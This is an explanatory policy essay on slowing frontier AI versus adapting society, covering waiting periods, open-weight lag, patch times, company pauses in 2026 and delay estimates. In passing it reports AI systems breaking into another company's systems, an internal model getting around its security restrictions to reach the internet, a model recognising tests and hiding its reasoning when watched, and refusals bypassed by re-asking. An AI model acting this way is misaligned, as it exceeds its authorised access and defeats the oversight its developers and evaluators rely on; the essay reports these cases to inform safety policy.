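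Häggström changed his mind because Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He assumed, generously in his view, that six more generations of models remain before people can no longer stop AI, and that nothing advances during the waits. The waits would then total 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

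Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. He asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that would bind the whole industry and that an agency could lengthen. By Häggström's method, six such waits add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for. But researchers would keep working with older models during the waits, and the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests a delay of only about two to five months. A fixed waiting period of this length is therefore unlikely to provide the delay Amodei thinks would make a large difference, unless the agency extends it or other measures add to it.

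Häggström's comparison doesn't prove that stopping is the only safe choice, because drivers in fog can continue safely if they go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Likewise, if evaluators could reliably detect a dangerous capability one model in advance, developers could continue at a speed that let them stop in time. The comparison is an argument against pacing only if evaluators can see as little as Häggström thinks. METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest that evaluators see little, although METR's staff could see enough to notice the acceleration.

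### Is the danger too speculative?

A common objection is that slowing AI would give up real benefits to prevent a disaster that has only been predicted. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and experts have overestimated the dangers of new technology before. In 1974, biologists worried about genetic experiments that turned out to be much safer than they feared.

Amodei admits that the year's worst AI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he argues that more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That figure is a guess, but people have already observed agents acting against their developers' wishes and capabilities rising, so the forecast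 requires only that both continue together. Human extinction is a much larger step from there, and the incidents offer less support for it.

Supporters of a slowdown also reply that disaster need not be likely for their argument to hold. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction and a slowdown would halve that chance. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Critics can fairly answer that the 2% is made up, and that multiplying enormous stakes by an invented probability will justify almost anything. Such calculations are a good reason to take the danger seriously and try to estimate it better, but a poor guide to how long a slowdown should last.

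Waiting for proof also carries a risk, because by the time a permanent loss of control has been demonstrated, it is too late to prevent it. The benefits of going fast are partly speculative too. Nobody can confirm in advance Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

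## What is the case for adapting instead, and how fast can societies adapt?

People who favour adaptation usually accept that AI could do serious harm, but they doubt anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long. They would rather use the available time to make it less harmful. That works only if hospitals, companies and governments can strengthen their defences before the capability spreads. The best recent data come from software security, where many organisations are too slow.

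### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Restrictions on models affect the first two steps, while adaptation affects the last three. They call an adaptation "avoidance" if it makes dangerous use less common, "defence" if it keeps dangerous use from causing the initial harm, and "remedy" if it limits the damage afterwards.

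In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. The criminal wants to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign government.

- **Avoidance:** The manufacturer makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government makes punishment more likely.
- **Defence:** The manufacturer trains its staff, installs software that flags suspicious emails, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
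- **Remedy:** The manufacturer keeps some false documents among the real ones, so the buyer cannot trust what it bought. The government also discourages experienced engineers from working for the buyer, because documents alone often do not explain how to build a weapon.

Together, these measures can greatly reduce harm even if none of them works perfectly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals would make 1,000 successful attacks if nobody adapted. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from each success, then 100 attacks succeed and total damage falls by 95%. That would be an excellent result against fraud, but much less reassuring against attacks where a single success could kill millions of people.

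Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle that a society has to keep repeating. People identify and assess a risk, then identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. For example, a company might learn from published tests that a new model writes convincing emails, compare staff training with better filters, and later send its employees fake phishing emails to see whether fewer respond.

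Each step can take a long time. AI often contributes to harm indirectly, so its effects are harder to trace than those of smoking. The best response may not exist yet, just as car makers once had no airbags. Somebody also has to pay for the response and staff it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the framework, cites cars as a success because road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, but by then people had been driving for more than half a century.

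### Toner's argument against nonproliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argued that governments could not keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into them. Toner agreed that AI might help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, that some people would try, and that one success could be catastrophic, but she disagreed about the remedy.

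Her reason is that once someone has reached a given level of AI performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching only the few companies with the most computing power. But stopping novices from hacking a power grid would require restricting every model that could help them, and more developers can afford to make such a model each year.

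Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by 90% every two years, the rate the company Mosaic claimed for matching GPT-3's performance. After six years the model would cost $100,000, and authorities who once had to inspect only a handful of companies would have to inspect small businesses. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so the authorities would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough land.

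The cost of running a model falls too. Toner wrote that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models that fit on consumer chips have matched frontier performance within a year.

Some supporters of open-weight models conclude from this that nobody should restrict them, but Toner thinks this leaves the danger unsolved. She proposes building defences during the adaptation buffer, before the capability is widely available. For cyberattacks, governments could help the owners of critical infrastructure rework their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop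 vaccines that work against many strains, and stockpile protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as examples.

The buffer gets longer if the capability spreads later or if people see it coming earlier. Toner therefore supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. She also wants more trials of how much models help people carry out dangerous tasks. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help a novice make a known pathogen.

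Toner's argument is strong against permanent restriction but does not count against a delay of a year or two, which she herself favours. She reports that when she questions advocates of nonproliferation, many want roughly the same delay. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the delay.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case, with more emphasis on the harm to liberty. They argue that restricting AI is a brittle strategy because it depends entirely on controlling access to the models. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train them, the restriction fails everywhere at once. Resilience divides the work of defence among many organisations, so one failure does less damage.

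They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features:

1. It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects and not harm that has happened.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

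An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification, particularly if a less restrictive alternative exists. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release as fairly ordinary and a licence for every new model as much less ordinary. By their test, a waiting period enacted by Congress would be precautionary, but it would not bypass normal government. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI system, a rule on the company restricts the party responsible. Their objections therefore apply much more to rules against misuse than to rules against loss of control.

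Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for adapting is computer security. The internet let malicious programs spread from machine to machine, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their operating systems and browsers, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict computers. Security researchers also built fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan think fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. They admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

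The comparison with fuzzers applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, made this distinction in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, where he said that Anthropic's model Mythos stood out because it could turn a suspected flaw into a working attack at scale. If attackers no longer need much skill for that step, experience with fuzzers is a less reliable guide.

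Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as an example of a technology that was harmfully restricted. To stop criminals from hiding their messages, the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. These efforts nearly held back a technology that protects the public and is now essential to online banking and shopping. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back.

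This example also weakens their argument that AI restrictions would keep growing because each new model would seem to require more control. The encryption rules did not keep growing, and courts and officials eventually reversed them. Something similar happened on a smaller scale after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

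For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But they are still restrictions, and they too depend on chokepoints. A single supplier that fills orders without checking them could undo much of the benefit.

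### How long is the buffer?

Researchers can estimate part of the buffer by measuring how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which only their developers control. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, put the average lag at around three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average of four months since January 2026.

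The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026 and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent figure, from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), is 6 to 7 months.

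| Source | Published | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Cyberattack | 5.7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6–7 |

AISI gave each model 70 separate tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with at least ten years' experience. On these tasks, the better open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. Safeguards did little to stop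 the testers, who could get past the few refusals by asking again.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so these results do not show that the models could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warned that the lag measured in July did not show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos, which had been an unusually large advance. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. SC Media reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

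The buffer can be longer or shorter than the lag. It can start before a closed model comes out, if someone forecasts the model's abilities or its developer gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing. It can also end before an open-weight equivalent exists, if someone steals the closed model or gets around its safeguards. Still, defenders who start work when a closed model appears can expect roughly half a year to prepare.

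### How quickly do organisations repair known flaws?

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches. Its 2026 edition uses the American government's catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which organisations have strong reasons to repair. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue, down from 38%.

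One reason is that the median organisation had about 50% more of these flaws to repair. An organisation that repaired 38% of 100 flaws in 2024 and 26% of 150 in 2025 would have repaired 38 and then 39. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations did as much work as before and fell behind because there was more to do. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, similarly concludes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind, based on more than a billion repair records that his company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon.

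These figures combine many kinds of organisation. Hospitals, power companies and small firms may well be slower than the median, since Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among today's under-defended systems.

The median repair takes 43 days, which is well within the buffer of four to seven months, but that figure presumably describes only the repairs that organisations completed, and they left about three-quarters of the catalogued flaws without a full repair. It also covers only flaws that somebody has already found. When a new model finds an unknown flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it, write a repair and distribute it before a hospital can install anything.

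The number of flaws also matters. Suppose an organisation can repair 40 serious flaws a year, and a new model reveals 100 in the software it uses. Even if the organisation did nothing else, it would need 30 months to repair them all. The table shows how long it would be exposed under different policies, again with invented numbers.

| Policy | Buffer in months | Months to repair 100 flaws | Months exposed |
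|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Buffer twice as long | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Repairs twice as fast | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Both | 12 | 15 | 3 |

Doubling the speed of repair saves half the repair time, while doubling the buffer saves the length of the original buffer, so faster repair is better whenever repairs take more than twice as long as the buffer. This supports investing in defence, although doubling the speed of repair may be harder or more expensive than doubling the buffer. A sensible organisation would also fix the most damaging flaws first, so its risk would fall faster than the number of unrepaired flaws.

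### The first real test

In autumn 2026 AI tools helped to reveal so many serious software flaws that people began to talk of "Black October". Lambert (2026), a researcher who works on open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He took reports that emergency responders were strained as a sign that the system was working, since more people were being brought in to repair software. He may be right, because finding a flaw is the first step towards repairing it and publishing one is not an attack. But he also expected the rise in discoveries to take a long time to level off.

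Kapoor and Narayanan rely partly on programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, and they want more of them. But the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how such programmes have been closing because they received more reports than they could handle. One of these was for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Paying for more reports will not help much unless someone also pays people to check them and make the repairs.

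Publishing a security fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Even users who install every update the day it arrives may therefore be too late, so software makers will have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

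Open-weight models help defenders too. Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common type of flaw, at about 17 cents per flaw, roughly an eighth of the cost. Hugging Face used the same model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Cheap detection would let a small hospital find its flaws, but the hospital would still need someone to fix them, preferably without switching off equipment that patients are using.

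### How fast are companies and workers adjusting?

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change employment slowly. Before a new capability affects many jobs, companies have to build products with it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They think the rapid, widespread job losses that Amodei has predicted are unlikely. They do not make the same argument about misuse, because an attacker needs none of this preparation.

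Their evidence comes partly from the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety but agrees about jobs. He observed that American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

This is good evidence that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about people who are starting their careers. A company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so young people may have trouble finding work while experienced employees do well. At first, this would barely change overall unemployment. If adoption has been slow because current AI tools are hard to fit into a company's work, better tools could speed it up.

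Companies seem to be giving AI agents work before they have learned how to supervise them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies were using AI agents at least moderately. All the companies surveyed already used AI, so the proportion among companies in general must be lower. Only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The paper also lists cases in which agents leaked sensitive information or wiped out a company's code.

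Slow adoption gives workers more time to retrain and governments more time to help them. But it also delays defence, because a hospital that wants to protect itself with AI must first buy the tool, test it and train its staff.

Governments may also be slow to notice that workers need help. Bernardi and colleagues warn that major labour market disruption could cause unrest and economic hardship harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. William Ogburn estimated that American states took at least 45 years to adjust their accident laws to industrial work. A government that waits for unemployment to rise before it designs new benefits could leave people without support for years, although one that acts earlier has to guess who will need them.

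### What supporters of adaptation concede

Toner does not offer the adaptation buffer as an answer to loss of control. People have long dealt with technologies that give criminals and terrorists more power, but never with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that her strategy would work if AI advanced very quickly. If governments had to deal with several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and an international crisis within a few years, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if infrastructure proved very hard to protect, or if someone found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

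Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI. A society could avoid this by limiting automation where the stakes are high, defend against it by requiring human approval and audits, and remedy it by removing AI systems that have made harmful decisions. These measures could work well while people are still in charge. But the remedy would work only if some agency still had the power to remove the systems, and people who had lost control would lack that power.

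Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, and they describe the American federal government as bad at the work it requires. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations have to change how they work. Restricting a few companies is more tempting, since the president can do it alone and the companies that create the risk pay most of the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that don't invest in resilience to fall back on measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

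Kapoor and Narayanan criticise restriction partly because it would require governments to take on more and more work. But resilience also requires a great deal from the same governments, which is a serious problem for an argument about what they should do now. Spreading the defence among many organisations helps when an attacker has to get past several of them in turn, as a would-be bioterrorist might, but it helps less when an attacker can choose among thousands of hospitals and needs only one that is badly protected.

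Jackson offers a more selfish reason to invest. He argues that AI accidents may become a normal part of life, because AI is entering systems so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee every failure. A country that limits the damage keeps more of the benefit. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses 10. The second country's total net gain matches the first's eight years after the first one started, and then moves ahead. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical too, but his argument might persuade a finance minister who is unmoved by warnings about catastrophe.

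### Countries with little capacity to adapt

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people can download it almost anywhere, but some countries will need longer than others to prepare for it. If a capability spreads after 6 months, a country that needs 12 months to prepare is exposed for 6 months, while one that needs 48 is exposed for 42.

Poorer countries can copy some defences cheaply. A repair to widely used software protects anyone who installs it, and an effective vaccine works in any country that can buy and distribute it. Other defences depend on people and institutions that take much longer to develop, such as reliable clinics, a competent police force and enough electrical engineers to restart a power grid after an attack. Governments in poorer countries are also less likely to have contacts at AI companies who would warn them about a new capability before its release.

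Companies in the United States and China make most of the decisions about publishing model weights, and how well their own countries are defended is an unreliable guide to how well others are. Rich governments and AI companies could help by paying for security work abroad and by including poorer countries in programmes that give defenders early access. Much of that help would have to begin years before the dangerous model existed, because half a year is too short to train engineers or build a health service.

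## Which ways of slowing AI work, and by how much?

Half a year is little time to prepare for a dangerous capability, so it matters how much time a slowdown would add. The measures that AI companies tried or proposed in 2026 would probably delay the most powerful systems by a few days to a few months. Measures that slow the research behind future models cause the longest delays, much longer than those from postponing one stage in the building of one model.

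### Where each measure acts

To build a frontier model, a developer looks for better methods, pretrains a model with them, and then trains it further. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer then tests the model, uses it internally, and may sell it.

| Measure | What the developer has to do | What can continue |
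|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Start one large training run later | Research, other training, sales |
| Waiting period | Keep each new model out of capabilities research for a fixed time | Research with older models, safety work, sales |
| Research compute cap | Spend no more than a set amount of computing power on improving capabilities | Research under the cap, safety work, sales |
| Capability threshold with a safety case | Show that a model is safe enough before going past a stated level of ability | Everything below the threshold |
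| Limit relative to people | Stop at an agreed level until safeguards or human abilities improve | Everything below the limit |
| Release delay | Hold back a finished model | All research and internal use |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Such delays can still give people time to prepare for misuse.

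### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed its other development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The pause in training its latest models for release lasted two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

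OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run. The people who tested Astra's safety had told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. So the pause gave the company time for more testing, but the inconclusive result did not stop the release.

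In September another internal OpenAI model got around its security restrictions and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

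Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release between February and June. In August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for several weeks it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

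| Measure | Dates in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Ended |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning before release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Ended |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ended |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Apparently ended |
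| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | From September | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced release was for October | No new release date |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | November to at least January | Continuing |
| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Continuing |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period | Announced 30 November | In force |

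It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause is over. OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, mentions the pause but not whether it has ended. By then the company had published scores for GPT-6.2 and for a better, unnamed internal model, so its pretraining had advanced, but the scores don't show when it trained either model.

Anthropic kept releasing products for most of the autumn. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, lists the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

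Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so outsiders can't check that the company moved it. There is some evidence that it did. On 26 October, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic said in a document for investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

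### Estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much three of these measures would delay two milestones. The earlier milestone is the full automation of AI research. The later one is the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
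|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, the project estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later.

The estimates for waiting periods assume that the rule applies to every new AI model, with the 60-day rule starting in January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately to see when superintelligence would arrive. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because delays accumulate over successive AI models. But each wait slows researchers by much less than its full length, since they can keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

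Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need 120 days to develop their next model with help from an older one, but only 90 days with help from the newest. If they have to wait 60 days before using the newest, they do half the work with the older model during the wait and the other half with the newest in 45 days. The next model therefore takes 105 days instead of 90, a delay of 15 days. Over six generations, the waits would total 360 days but delay progress by only 90.

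A waiting period of *W* days delays each new model by *W* × (1 − *s*/*f*) days, where *s* is the speed of research with the older model and *f* is the speed with the newest. In the example, *s*/*f* is 0.75. If the newest model made researchers three times as fast as the older one did, the same 60-day wait would delay each new model by 40 days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is a good one because the more each model speeds up work on the next, the longer the delay.

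Companies could weaken the rule by improving a model in many small steps. Amodei proposes a wait for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might argue that no single step was significant. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule would cover every improvement.

### Why six weeks shrink to a few days

Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but did not stop its research. If its researchers find better methods between November and January, they can use them in the January run and get a better model than in November. They lose several weeks of help from the new model, but only once, and they can use older models in the meantime.

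Amodei nevertheless called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and the AI Futures Project can both be right, since the delay might let a competitor overtake Anthropic while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

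The project thinks its estimate is slightly too low. One possible reason is that Anthropic also moved staff to security and monitoring, which would have slowed research as well if many of them had been improving capabilities. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says a significant number of researchers did move from capabilities to safety work.

### How far to trust the model

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI research and how much that automation will speed up progress. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the methods. If a new method lets a developer get the same result from half as many chips, effective compute has doubled.

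An important step in the forecast is what the project calls an automated coder. A company has one when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters must estimate how much effective compute this would take, and they used to base their estimate on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what task length would correspond to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would steepen.

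The forecasters now prefer to start from "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, three doublings would take them to 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. This is closer to what the forecasters want to know, but uplift is hard to measure. METR found Anthropic employees' productivity estimates to be very weak evidence.

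Lifland stresses that the delay estimates are highly uncertain and that each is the middle of a wide range. Gould and Bostock's similar results come from the same model, so they are not independent confirmation. A waiting period would delay progress less if AI turned out to help little with research, but there would then be less reason to want one.

Lifland and his colleagues favour a pause, and their finding that milder measures achieve little supports their case. That is a reason to check their assumptions, but they do not dismiss Amodei's measures. They call the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcome it as practice for longer ones. The simple example above gives an independent reason to expect short delays, whatever the exact numbers.

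### Research compute caps or safety cases?

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Researchers test ideas by training many experimental models, so less computing power means fewer or smaller experiments. Amodei would rather set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them until safety and security have improved to match.

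Developers would have to make a safety case before passing such a threshold. Altman took a similar position at the United Nations in September, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He said that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In principle this approach fits the danger better than a cap, because it causes little delay if safety research goes well but can stop a company for years if the research goes badly. A cap slows harmless and dangerous progress alike, and it provides no way to judge how slow is slow enough.

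But someone has to decide whether the safety case is good enough. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but thinks they would have to make contested judgements, because risk assessment is still so primitive. A regulator can decide whether a company has exceeded a compute cap without judging whether its model is safe.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps a separate one that it treats as the real one. Astra's release is another reason for doubt, because OpenAI went ahead even though the testers could not reach a conclusion about its safety. A safety case would have stopped the release only if somebody had the authority to block it when the test results were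 inconclusive.

A compute cap would have to be tight to cause much delay. ChinaTalk points out that each further step in AI capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that loses half its computing power falls behind by only about 0.3 of a step, and it has to lose 90% to fall behind by a whole one. A cap on research would also slow the discovery of better methods, so the company would fall further behind over time. But the methods researchers still found would let them do more under the same cap, so the regulator might have to keep lowering it.

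For now Lifland has the better argument, because a threshold is only as reliable as the tests that show whether a model has reached it and whether its safeguards work. As those tests improve, Amodei's approach should become more attractive. A government could combine the two approaches by imposing a cap and raising it for any company once outside evaluators accept its safety case.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a milder approach. A government would set thresholds for when automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would slow the most dangerous work without making the companies idle, but it would require the same difficult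 judgements about risk. Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing research this way outweigh the drawbacks, and they want the government to prepare for it without committing to it.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In an essay on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the limit to cover even well-behaved systems, because people might still lose control of a perfectly aligned AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

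In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. But they thought preventing superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

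OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

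*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the logarithms of OpenAI models' scores on text they had not seen in training. The text came from the company's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The table's last column converts the scores back into average probabilities, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

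| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 converses fluently | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 benefits from writing out its reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | Answers to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68–0.7 | More new abilities, of unknown kinds | About 50% |

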